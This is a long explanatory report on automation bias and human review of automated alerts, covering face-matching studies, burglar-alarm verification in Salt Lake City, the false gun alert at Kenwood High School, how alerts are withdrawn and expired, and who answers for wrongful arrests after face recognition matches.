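Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Many recent experiments on it use faces because the researchers know the right answer. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each and asked whether each pair showed the same person. After the faces disappeared, participants saw a simulated face recognition system's answer and could change their own. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

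Participants were right 65.3% of the time alone and 78.9% after seeing the system's answer, but they would have done better still by always using the system's answer. When they switched to its answer, they corrected 1,513 mistakes and created 138 new ones. Most of their remaining mistakes came from rejecting correct advice.

On the pairs that the system got wrong, people's accuracy fell by 31% when they had ten seconds to look and by about 45% when they had less time. The difference between those figures may be due to chance, since the system made only two errors at each viewing time. Participants who had been guessing switched to the wrong answer on 33% of these pairs, compared with 7% for those who had felt sure. Participants couldn't look at the faces again, so they had no new information to help them settle a disagreement with the system.

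People also miss errors that should be easy to catch. In *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) tested a system that erred only on the face pairs people found easiest, which people judged with over 89% accuracy. Participants still often failed to correct the system.

Experienced people catch more automated errors than inexperienced people, but they still miss many. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI rating. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the AI was right but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

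Other studies find much weaker effects. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. One group switched to wrong advice in 9.0% of cases and the other in 3.9%, and both rejected correct advice more often than they switched to wrong advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field, while many of the other nine used paid online volunteers with no stake in the result. Laboratory percentages may therefore overstate the problem among professionals, although the radiologists were professionals too.

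### How to show a match to a reviewer

Reviewers do somewhat better when they see a score than when they see only a verdict. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) gave Londoners 160 pairs of faces, of which only 16 showed two different people. One group saw the system's similarity score and the other saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups were equally good at telling matches from mismatches, but the group without scores shifted towards answering "match" and became overconfident about the pairs where the system was least certain.

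Rare errors are hard to catch even when no machine is involved. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier research in which people comparing pairs missed a quarter of the mismatches when half of the pairs were mismatched, and nearly half of the mismatches when only a tenth of the pairs were. A person reviewing very precise alerts has the same problem, because nearly every alert is correct.

A score can also change how alike two faces look to the reviewer. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 people to compare a suspect's picture with three candidates, all presumably innocent, with randomly assigned scores of 98, 90 and 84. On average, participants rated the likeness of the candidate with 98 at 4.21 out of 7, and that of the candidate with 84 at 3.20. The scores did not affect whom participants finally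 picked.

In a second task, the researchers replaced the scores with randomly assigned life stories. Of the participants who picked anyone, 51% chose the man who supposedly had convictions for similar crimes, compared with the third expected from an even split. This doesn't prove that a criminal record sways people more than a score does, because the candidates were all Black in one task and all white in the other. But a reviewer doesn't need to know about a record to compare two faces. Being good at recognizing faces may not protect reviewers from bias. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025) found that a prior statement about whether the faces matched influenced people's decisions whatever their talent for faces, though only one of the 195 participants was exceptionally good.

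Stewart and Kukucka suggest shuffling the candidates and hiding the score and any background information until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. They also suggest adding some faces of people who can't be guilty, such as people who died before the crime. This would show how often reviewers pick a wrong face and give them some false cases to find.

Recording a judgement first doesn't remove the bias. Hua's participants did so and still switched to wrong answers, although the record made those 138 switches visible. Letting reviewers choose when to see the machine's answer doesn't solve the problem either. In the first experiment of *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 80 people asked for the answer on 27% of the trials where they had the choice, and their overall accuracy was no better than when they always saw it.

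The software can also withhold its answer when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians, and the drawback was more missed cases.

Rejecting an alert should also be as easy as approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI-suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra effort. A form that requires a written reason only for a rejection therefore makes approval more likely.

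### When a person and a machine together beat either one

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations. So when the AI is more accurate than the person, letting the person overrule it lowers accuracy on average.

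These averages cover very different tasks, and there are exceptions. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), an earlier review by the same team found that the pair beat both the person and the AI in tasks where people alone were better than the AI. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) examined seven sets of medical readings, and the pair did better than either alone in three of them, one with X-rays and two with endoscopy. In the other four, the doctors failed to recognise when the AI was wrong.

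Kokje and colleagues describe another success, in which researchers statistically combined the judgements of one trained face examiner and an algorithm and got every answer right. The examiner wasn't deciding whether to accept the algorithm's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this is only a correlation.

All this favours asking the reviewer a different question from the one the machine answered, as HMRC's wage check did. A reviewer who rejects some true alerts may still be worth having if a wrong action does far more harm than a missed case.

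### Burglar alarms in Salt Lake City

Police have decades of experience with burglar alarms, which are nearly always false. A burglar alarm typically detects motion, so an employee who forgot the code can set it off just as a burglar can. American City & County's *Salt Lake Police Cut False Alarms By 90 Percent* reports that some American police departments were using 25% to 30% of their patrol resources on alarm calls, of which 98% to 99% were false.

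In Salt Lake City, over 99% of burglar alarms were false. Salt Lake City Police Department's *The False Alarm Solution* (2001) describes officers who were growing complacent and took up to 40 minutes to arrive, too late to catch anyone. The city had tried charging for false alarms, but according to Governing, a magazine about local government, the fees didn't reduce them enough. From 1 December 2000, the city required an eyewitness, usually a private guard, to confirm a burglar alarm before police would come.

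| Year | Alarms police attended | Genuine alarms among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 10,542 | 97 |
| 1999 | 8,236 | 23 |
| 2000 | 9,439 | 64 |
| 2001 | 898 | 5 |
| 2002 | 803 | 10 |
| 2007 | 635 | 8 |

Police visits in Salt Lake City fell by 90% in a year and stayed down, according to the city's police department. Las Vegas, which had introduced a similar rule in 1991, also reported a 90% fall.

The last column apparently leaves out most of the burglaries that guards confirmed, so it doesn't necessarily mean that police stopped reaching real burglaries. Security Sales & Integration's *False Alarms Drop 88% in Salt Lake City* lists 31 requests from guards in the first three months. Fifteen were for burglaries, 12 of them in January and February 2001, more than the five genuine alarms in the table for that whole year. The other 16 were for doors left open. So about half of the guards' requests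 concerned a burglary, compared with fewer than one in a hundred alarms before. The numbers are small, but the guards had information that no motion sensor had, because they had gone to the building and looked.

Alarm companies object that confirmation delays the police. SDM, a trade magazine, quotes the Security Industry Alarm Coalition as saying that the rule gives citizens less protection and that fewer than 30 of about 18,000 American police departments use a form of it. SecurityInfoWatch's *Verified Response Law Isn't Working*, an industry column, cites a poll in which only 10% of Salt Lake City's voters felt better protected. Delay is a fair concern in a town where police arrive within five minutes, but police in Salt Lake City took so long before the rule that only a very slow guard would have lengthened the wait.

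There was little or no effect on burglary. American City & County reports that burglaries fell 1.9% in 2001, according to a recount that excluded shoplifting and other thefts, and rose 3% the next year. Citywide totals can't show whether particular burglars escaped because police came later.

The coalition prefers a cheaper check, in which the alarm company calls two phone numbers before it asks for police. This can prevent police requests for the many alarms that owners set off themselves, because the owner can explain what happened. It does little for an empty building, since the company usually still asks for police if nobody answers. Operators can also listen to live sound from the site, which is cheap too, but the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing notes that 80% of the alarms London operators passed on after listening were still false.

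### Reviewing pictures of guns

Omnilert sells software that looks for guns in footage from a school's existing cameras. According to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, the company's staff review each alert above a set threshold before passing it to the school, and school officials then decide whether to call police. A service could save the time this review takes by alerting the school directly, but someone at the school would then have to make the first check. That person might know, as a remote reviewer couldn't, that the drama class is using a prop gun. But they would also see very few alerts and get little practice at judging them.

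To compare the two arrangements, a buyer would need to know how many alerts the software raises, how many the reviewers reject, and how many of those rejected showed real guns. Omnilert's claim that more than 600 schools have its technology provides none of these figures. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) mentions a district whose system successfully identified six real firearms, but this doesn't show how many false alerts there were. Staff review didn't prevent the alert at Kenwood High School in Maryland, where police allegedly detained teenagers at gunpoint over a bag of Doritos after the alert had been cancelled.

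A school may give up on a system that raises too many false alerts. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that Hempfield Area High School switched off another company's detector, which the school had been helping to train, after the detector kept mistaking everyday items for guns.

Reviewers also see only what the software flags, so they can't catch a weapon it misses. A survivor of a January 2025 school shooting in Nashville is suing Omnilert because its system didn't flag the attacker's pistol, according to PCWPlus' *Pert indított egy iskolai lövöldözés túlélője az AI-fegyverfelismerő cég ellen*.

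### When the number of alerts triples

If a system raises 1,000 alerts a day and each takes 30 seconds to review, the reviews take 8 hours and 20 minutes, which is more than one person can do in an eight-hour shift. Two reviewers who each spend six hours a day on alerts can handle them comfortably.

If volume triples to 3,000 alerts, reviewing them at 30 seconds each takes 25 hours, but the two reviewers still have only 12 hours between them. They can cut the time to about 14 seconds per alert, or keep to 30 seconds and review only 1,440. If they keep to 30 seconds, the outcome depends on what happens to the other 1,560 alerts.

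The table is based on assumed rates: one alert in ten is right, a reviewer with 30 seconds misjudges 5% of both right and wrong alerts, and a rushed reviewer misjudges 20%.

| Situation | Wrong actions a day | Real cases rejected or dropped a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 alerts, all reviewed | 45 | 5 |
| 3,000 alerts, all reviewed in a hurry | 540 | 60 |
| 3,000 alerts, unreviewed ones go ahead | 1,469 | 7 |
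| 3,000 alerts, unreviewed ones expire | 65 | 163 |
| 3,000 alerts, unreviewed ones wait | 65 | 7, but the queue grows by 1,560 alerts a day |

If unreviewed alerts can trigger actions, tripling the number of alerts causes 33 times as many wrong actions. Holding alerts in a queue causes delays that the table doesn't show. After five days, a new alert would wait more than five working days for review, which is too late for a gun alert and a serious problem for a frozen account.

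In the same surge, a burglar alarm company without time to make its two calls would have to either send police without checking or send nobody. Under Salt Lake City's rule, police don't respond to an alarm that no guard has visited, so a surge can't flood them with false calls, but real burglaries could go unanswered. Reviewers of gun images can't let alerts expire, so their employer needs spare staff or a higher alert threshold. At five minutes each, independent lookups would take 83 hours a day for even 1,000 daily alerts, so they are practical only after a quicker check has removed most of the alerts.

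Hurrying is probably the most common response, because nobody has to decide to do it. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) argues that time pressure and productivity targets turn scrutiny into routine acceptance. An operator can prevent this by setting a minimum review time and deciding beforehand which alerts will expire and which will wait.

### Whether oversight mainly shifts blame

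Green (2022) argues that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms create a false sense of security and let vendors and agencies shirk accountability for the harm those algorithms cause. Experiments on automation bias support the claim about false security when a reviewer has only the machine's answer, but they don't support it for every check. HMRC's wage check, for example, prevented wrong suspensions in the pilot.

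There is some evidence that people blame the reviewer. In four experiments, Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues found that people blamed a human operator more if the machine had a manual mode, even when the operator had no time to use it (*The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*). According to ACSH's *The Illusion of Control*, the maker or the hospital still got more of the blame than the operator in the scenarios about surgery, X-rays and finance, but its share was smaller when an override existed.

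In four studies reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) described mistakes at a bank to about 1,800 people. Participants held an employee 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the employee's teammate was an AI than when it was another person. But Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy found no support for the shift in blame they had predicted when they ran two survey experiments, with representative American samples, about judges who used an algorithm. All of these studies measure opinions about invented cases, so they show that blame can move to the reviewer, but not that this is the main effect of a real check.

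How responsible reviewers feel depends on whether they have a choice. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI left each participant six, four, two or one of the possible actions. Those with one action made the best decisions, because the researchers had made the AI perfectly accurate, but they felt less responsible for a crash than the others. Two options were enough to restore that sense of responsibility, but did not lead to better decisions than six.

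Participants could also reject every action, but they did so in under 2% of decisions, and rejecting couldn't save the drone. Reviewers of alerts are in much the same position if a refused alert goes to a colleague who approves it. An operator can follow a sample of refused alerts to see whether the action happened anyway.

Green would require agencies to provide evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and then to get democratic approval. For a single hand-off, the equivalent is to give reviewers some known false alerts before the connection goes live and count how many they stop.

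## Withdrawing, expiring and correcting alerts

A reviewer who rejects a false alert prevents the action only if everyone else who has the alert learns of the rejection. At a Maryland high school in 2025, armed police came even though reviewers had cancelled a false alert within two minutes. Other alerts are right at first but become wrong before anyone uses them, for example when police recover a stolen car but leave its plate on a hot list. Both problems require *withdrawal*, which means cancelling or correcting an alert so that everyone who received it stops acting on it.

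### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

Baltimore County's public schools have used Omnilert's gun-detection software since 2023. When it raises an alert, the district's safety staff look at the image and either validate the alert and call the police, or cancel it. Other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

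That Monday evening, 16-year-old Taki Allen was sitting outside Kenwood High School with teammates after football practice, eating Doritos and waiting for a ride home. At 7:04 p.m. the software raised an alert about him. Two members of the district's safety staff and a county police official reviewed the alert and had cancelled it by 7:06.

At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because school hours were over, that officer called the local precinct. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". This was 17 minutes after someone from the same police department had helped cancel the alert.

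WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reports that officers then arrived with guns drawn, ordered several people to the ground, and handcuffed and searched Allen. After finding him unarmed, they gathered around the picture from the alert, and several concluded that the object looked more like a bag than a weapon.

### How the principal missed the cancellation

Maryland's inspector general for education investigated and reported the following month. According to the Baltimore Banner's account of the findings, fifteen people received the Kenwood notification, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The principal got it as a text message, opened the link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone screen could overlook the cancellation, which came as another text.

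The principal also tried to contact the safety staff, as administrators are supposed to do, but noticed the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the school grounds.

The district told investigators that it had trained administrators in person before switching the system on. It provided no attendance logs, so the inspector general couldn't confirm this. There had been only a few meetings about the alerts and no individual training.

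The software has sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. So alerts in Baltimore County are normally cancelled, and a principal who receives one should expect it to be withdrawn within minutes. Yet the district relied on an easily missed text to announce cancellations, even though they were the more common and more useful message.

The inspector general recommended that the district:

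- review how many people receive alerts
- have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format
- train executive staff and police on the alert procedure twice a year

The district said it would adopt the recommendations, and that it had retrained administrators and police in November.

### What each side says

The superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said the program "did what it was supposed to do", which was to raise an alert for people to check. Her description fits the first two minutes. The police said their officers had responded appropriately "based on the information provided at the time". The department knew about the cancellation, although the officers on the scene may not have.

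An Omnilert spokesperson said the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun. The inspector general instead attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand. Allen saw the picture that evening and disagreed that it looked like a gun.

Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, believes racial bias played a part, and asks whether the principal would have called the police about white students. The inspector general found no bias in the software because it doesn't use race or gender. That finding doesn't answer Davis's question about the principal or show that false alerts are equally common for everyone, which would require a count by group. Davis says Allen is in therapy and avoids the benches where police detained him.

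Allen and three teammates sued the school board, the county, Omnilert and individual officials on 17 November 2026, and no court has ruled on their claims. They say officers handcuffed all four of them. Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, a summary of the case by the students' lawyers, adds a detail missing from the official timeline. It says the principal sent the school resource officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether the alert was still active, and that the officer forwarded the screenshot, which could not update when the alert changed.

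*Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026) charges that there were too few safeguards against a police response to a cancelled alert. Administrators were expected to go through the safety office, but nothing stopped a cancelled alert from reaching the police by another route. This charge fits the timeline better than the broader one quoted in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026), that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". The district had a review procedure, and the reviewers followed it.

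The lawyers also say the alert gave a 90% probability of a gun. If the software often shows figures this high, they can't be the chance that a gun is present, because so few of its alerts have needed the police.

### Entries that outlive the facts

The Kenwood alert was wrong from the start. More often, an error on a hot list is an entry that was once correct but is now out of date. If police recover a stolen car and nobody removes its plate number from the list, the next person they stop in it will probably be the owner.

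Los Angeles police cars use three hot lists with different expiry rules, according to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General. Manual entries on the police department's own list expire after three days, but entries on the county sheriff's list and the state list never expire automatically. A Los Angeles police officer who finds an outdated entry on the sheriff's list can't delete it, so other patrol cars may keep receiving the same alert.

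In August and September 2025, officers with in-car readers confirmed 161 alerts as correct plate matches and then found that the vehicle hadn't been stolen. In the same period, 337 alerts led to the recovery of a stolen vehicle. Some of the 161 may have had other causes, such as an owner reporting a car stolen when a relative had borrowed it. The department also doesn't fully record what officers do after an alert.

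Outdated entries accumulate even if police rarely forget to remove them. Suppose a police force lists 50 stolen cars a day, each car stays missing for ten days on average (with the same chance of recovery every day), and the force forgets to remove one entry in 50 after the car is recovered. The table shows the list after a year.

| Expiry rule | Missing cars on the list, out of 500 | Out-of-date entries | Out-of-date share of the list |
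|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 355 | 42% |
| 30 days | 475 | 20 | 4% |
| 3 days | 130 | Fewer than 1 | Under 1% |

The share of alerts that are out of date could be even higher than the share of entries that are, because owners drive their recovered cars every day, while thieves may hide stolen cars or change their plates.

A three-day limit would be far too short for a list of stolen cars, since it would drop three-quarters of those still missing. The limit does much less harm in Los Angeles, because the department also puts stolen cars on the state list. For a list without such a backup, a longer, renewable limit is better, so that an entry lapses at the end of it unless the police force confirms that it still wants the car.

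The FBI's national database, NCIC, has a slow form of renewal. Each month it sends police agencies the entries that are between 60 and 90 days old, and they must confirm that each is accurate and still outstanding. The database retires any entry that nobody confirms. Agencies must then reconfirm most kinds of entry every year, though states can arrange to recheck vehicles and plates only once. This catches forgotten entries but not recent mistakes, such as the four-day-old entry with an incomplete plate that led to the Plymouth stop.

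### Asking the agency that made the entry

NCIC relies on *hit confirmation* to catch recent mistakes. A hit is a match between a police query and an NCIC record, and under FBI rules a hit alone doesn't justify an arrest. Before arresting someone or seizing property, officers must ask the agency that entered the record whether the person or property is the one it describes, and whether the warrant or theft report is still valid. That agency must have someone available to answer at any hour.

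Nlets' *Hit Confirmation Transactions (YQ/YR)* describes the messages, which travel over Nlets, a network that links police agencies. The request includes the record's NCIC number, a case number and a priority. An urgent request, used when the hit is the only reason for holding someone, needs a response within 10 minutes, and a routine one within an hour. The entering agency can answer yes, no, "in process", or that the record is valid but the agency hasn't yet decided about extradition.

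If no answer comes, the officers' agency sends a second request, with a copy to the office that oversees the entering agency's use of the system. FBI rules require that office to take action, including cancelling the record. A third request also goes to the FBI. Michigan's unemployment system treated a claimant's silence as proof of fraud. Under the FBI rules, the agency that could have answered bears the consequence of not answering, because its record is cancelled.

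Hit confirmation is better than a second lookup because it checks the original report. In Plymouth, the database was missing the lost plate's small digits, which didn't match those on the car. The report of the lost plate could have shown them.

The procedure has two weaknesses. An agency can meet the ten-minute limit just by saying when it will have an answer. Nlets also describes confirmation as necessary once officers are detaining someone or seizing property, which is usually after the stop. Confirmation can prevent a wrongful arrest, but the officers may already have drawn their guns by then.

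There is little evidence on compliance. Utah BCI's *Audits* (2025), a presentation by the state's criminal records bureau, reports that 84% of audited agencies failed to meet NCIC's quality-control rules. The failures included missing aliases, incomplete case files and the wrong code for a make of gun, so the figure doesn't mean that 84% of records were wrong. The bureau asks agencies to explain missed hit confirmations but gives no rate for them. The Department of Justice's *CJIS Audit & Survey* (2019), a federal audit form, asks agencies a yes-or-no question about whether they respond within the time limits, which tests little more than whether they know the rule.

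Oregon State Police's *Results of 2015 NCIC Audit/Local Agency Reviews* (2015) found that agencies were rechecking warrants and protection orders by making sure they still had a copy, without asking the court that had issued them. This check can miss a withdrawn warrant because a copy may remain in the police file after the court withdraws it. Auditors had raised the same problem in the two previous audit cycles.

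### Building an alert that can be withdrawn

Every alert needs a unique identifier that stays with it through each hand-off, so people can tell which alert a cancellation refers to. An NCIC record number has ten characters, and the system calculates the last two from the other eight so it can reject most mistyped numbers. Licence plates have no such check digits, so the database could not use this method to detect that 34DTM was incomplete.

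An alert also needs an expiry time that suits how fast the facts change. An alert about a gun seen on camera might expire after ten minutes, and one about a stolen car after a month unless renewed. An expired alert can stay in the log, but nobody should act on it until someone renews it.

Immediately before acting, the receiver should use the identifier to look up the alert's current status. This protects receivers that missed the cancellation and those unknown to the sender because they got the alert second-hand. An earlier check may be out of date by the time the receiver acts, as one was in the AWS outage.

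The operator should decide beforehand what happens if the lookup fails. A bank can wait before freezing an account. Police will probably respond to a report of a gun anyway, but the dispatcher can tell them that nobody has confirmed it.

A cancellation should go to the same people by the same channel as the alert. That wasn't enough at Kenwood, where the alert and the cancellation both came by text. The cancellation should also change whatever the alert links to. If the word "cancelled" had appeared across the video, the principal would have seen it while enlarging the picture.

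Recipients should acknowledge a cancellation so that the sender can phone those who don't. Most people who miss a cancellation will do nothing, but any one of them could call the police. Suppose each recipient has a 5% chance of missing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one misses it is then 23% with five recipients and 54% with 15. If phone calls reach nine out of ten of those who missed it, the chance that at least one of the 15 still hasn't heard falls to 7%.

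The last part is repairing downstream records. Each organisation has to log where it sent the alert so that it can send any correction to the same places. NCIC already does something similar for new entries. It keeps each query for five days and notifies whoever made it if another agency enters a matching record in that time. It could use the same log to notify officers when an entry they relied on is cancelled. The notice should give the reason for the cancellation. If the entry was cancelled because police recovered a stolen car, last week's arrest of its driver may still be sound, but if the entry was a typing mistake, every decision based on it needs to be reviewed.

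Police who act on an alert also need a way to send corrections back to its source, since the people who meet the driver are often the first to discover the error. Plymouth's officers couldn't correct the entry that had misled them, and the Nebraska stop followed in July. Any force could be allowed to mark an entry as disputed, which would suspend its alerts until the force that owns the entry confirmed it. This would be safer than letting forces delete one another's entries, because one force could mistakenly delete another's entry for a car that really was stolen.

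### The Kenwood timeline with these safeguards

| Time | What happened | With the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 | Fifteen people receive the alert | The alert has a number, the label "under review" and an expiry time of 7:14 |
| 7:05–7:06 | Reviewers cancel it | The status changes, and "cancelled" appears on the image and video |
| 7:06–7:17 | The principal studies the video and misses the text | The principal sees the label, or gets a call from the safety office for not acknowledging the cancellation |
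| 7:17 | The principal contacts the school resource officer | The officer looks up the number and finds that the alert is cancelled |
| After 7:17 | The officer calls the precinct | The dispatcher makes the same check before sending anyone |
| 7:23 | Police arrive | If a car is already on its way, the dispatcher recalls it |
| Afterwards | Police have a record of a suspicious person with a weapon | The police correct the record and note that the alert was false |

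The design gives at least four chances to stop the response, and the lookups would work even if the principal had missed every message. But the lookups only work if every hand-off includes the alert's number. By the time patrol officers heard about the alert, it had become a report of a suspicious person. If nobody tells the dispatcher that a report began as a software alert, the dispatcher has nothing to look up. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law recommends much the same checks: cancellations should appear automatically in the dispatch system, dispatchers should verify an alert's status, and officers should know when a call began with an AI alert.

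A simpler change would be to send nothing to staff who receive alerts only for awareness until the reviewers have finished. That would have spared them nearly all the messages since 2023, and the principal would have had nothing to forward on 20 October. In a real emergency, though, the principal would learn of the gun a minute or two later, when locking the doors quickly could save lives. A district could reasonably choose either approach, but if it sends unreviewed alerts, it needs the other safeguards too.

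Reviewers who cancel more than 99 alerts in 100 may eventually cancel a real one. A principal who sees a gun through the window must be able to call the police whatever the system shows. The lawyers propose that designated reviewers agree before anyone overrides a cancellation, but this could delay the principal's call. It would be safer to treat the principal's sighting as a new report with its own number, and to require the reviewers' agreement only when the caller has no evidence beyond the cancelled alert.

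## Who answers for a wrong action

Someone has to run each of these safeguards, and someone has to be liable when one fails. But after a wrong action, every organisation in the chain usually has a defence that is partly true. The supplier says its output was only a lead, the operator says it relied on the tool, and the owner of the source record says it took no action against anybody. They can all be telling the truth, and the injured person can still find nobody to hold responsible. After Robert Williams's arrest, Detroit officers admitted that the computer had got it wrong, according to his lawyers at the ACLU. The agencies in Robert Dillon's case agreed that a face match isn't enough for an arrest, and the companies behind the itch.io outage each defended their own part in it.

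### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this difficulty in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, he wrote, that it is "difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible". Thompson rejected two common answers, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole. The person at the top may have had no way of knowing about the mistake, and blaming the whole organisation lets off the people who could have prevented it.

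He proposed judging each official separately, by asking whether that person's act or omission contributed to the outcome and whether they had a good excuse. Ignorance excuses only someone who had no duty to find out. On this view, a person's responsibility doesn't shrink as more people share it. In the Plymouth stop, one person typed an incomplete plate number and another looked up that number instead of the one on the car. Each can be fully responsible for their own mistake, whatever the other did.

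This works less well when nobody does anything very wrong. An employee who sends a notice, waits for the deadline and then follows the rule has made no serious mistake, and neither has the programmer who set the deadline. But somebody decided to connect the incoming reports to that deadline, and whoever approves a connection can reasonably be held responsible for how the connected parts work together.

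Computers give people more ways to avoid blame. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum pointed out that people treat bugs as unavoidable and use the computer as a scapegoat. Software companies claim ownership of their products but disclaim liability for them.

### The moral crumple zone

A person with little control over an automated system can also get more blame than they deserve when it fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, because the blame they take protects the system "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

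One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. The operators misjudged how much water was in the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling. Many accounts blamed the accident on human error. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised.

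The idea of a crumple zone fits an officer who gets an alert without a photograph and has seconds to act, but not the San Diego detective, who had the time and location of a camera's photograph of the red Alfa Romeo and ignored them. Calling him a crumple zone would excuse a mistake he could have avoided.

Operators don't always take all the blame. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island also criticised the operators' training, the control room and the regulator. Survey experiments on whether people blame the human reviewer have had mixed results.

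American police officers rarely pay damages for their own wrong actions. In *Police Indemnification* (2014), the law professor Joanna Schwartz found that governments paid about 99.98% of the money plaintiffs recovered in civil rights cases against officers in the forces she studied. Taxpayers fund these payments, though officers may still lose their jobs or reputations.

### Osorio v. Kilmer

In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky gave one of the clearest rulings so far on an arrest that followed a face match. The case began on 30 August 2024, when a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence. A teller refused, and the man left. Detective Ryan Kilmer took a still from the bank's security camera and ran it through face recognition software.

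*FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN* (Uniting Now, 2026) summarises the lawsuit's account of what followed. The software returned an old booking photo of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and a Facebook profile in another man's name. The lawsuit doesn't explain why Kilmer settled on Osorio, who allegedly looked very different from the man at the bank. When Kilmer applied for an arrest warrant, he wrote that he had used "investigatory tools" to identify the suspect but didn't mention the software.

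Police arrested Osorio in Florida in January 2025, by this account, and he spent more than two weeks in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska. He sued Kilmer the following January for false arrest and malicious prosecution. (ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) puts the arrest in 2024, the year of the attempted fraud.)

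Judge S. Chad Meredith refused Kilmer's request to dismiss the case. In ruling on such a request, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation of the law. No court has yet found that Kilmer did what Osorio alleges, and Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

Meredith started from the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which generally requires a warrant supported by probable cause, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* explains. Probable cause means reasonable grounds to believe the person committed a crime. Meredith ruled that police may not arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". According to Uniting Now, he compared relying on an unverified match to shaking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers to questions.

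Kilmer had a warrant, which usually protects an officer because a judge has already found probable cause. But an officer can lose that protection by knowingly or recklessly leaving out facts that would have changed the judge's mind. Meredith found "good reason" to believe that no judge would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio.

The second name alone might have been enough. If the search returned two different men, at most one of them could be the man at the bank. Without other evidence to separate them, the chance that Osorio was that man was at most 50%, and lower if the man at the bank might not be in the database.

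Kilmer also claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right clearly established at the time. He argued that no clearly established law covered what he had done. Meredith rejected the defence for now and, according to Uniting Now, thought the mistake was obvious. Under the department's policy, as quoted in the complaint, a face match is a lead that can't establish identity by itself.

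The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and officers can usually appeal a refusal of immunity before trial. Other judges may still find the ruling persuasive because its reasoning depends on ordinary rules about warrants, not on how this software works.

### Whether a better match would be enough

Meredith's ruling leaves open what would happen if a face search match by itself were nearly always right. *Plausible Cause*, a law review article, argues that probable cause depends on explanation rather than statistics. Police have to explain why the facts point to wrongdoing, so that a judge can examine their reasoning. On that view, a detective who can only report that the software picked someone has no explanation, however accurate the software is.

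However, courts accept DNA matches largely because of the statistics behind them. A judge might reasonably treat a search the same way if it had a measured precision of 99.8% on pictures like the one in the case. But nobody in the Osorio case appears to have known the precision for that picture and database, so the warrant would fail on either view.

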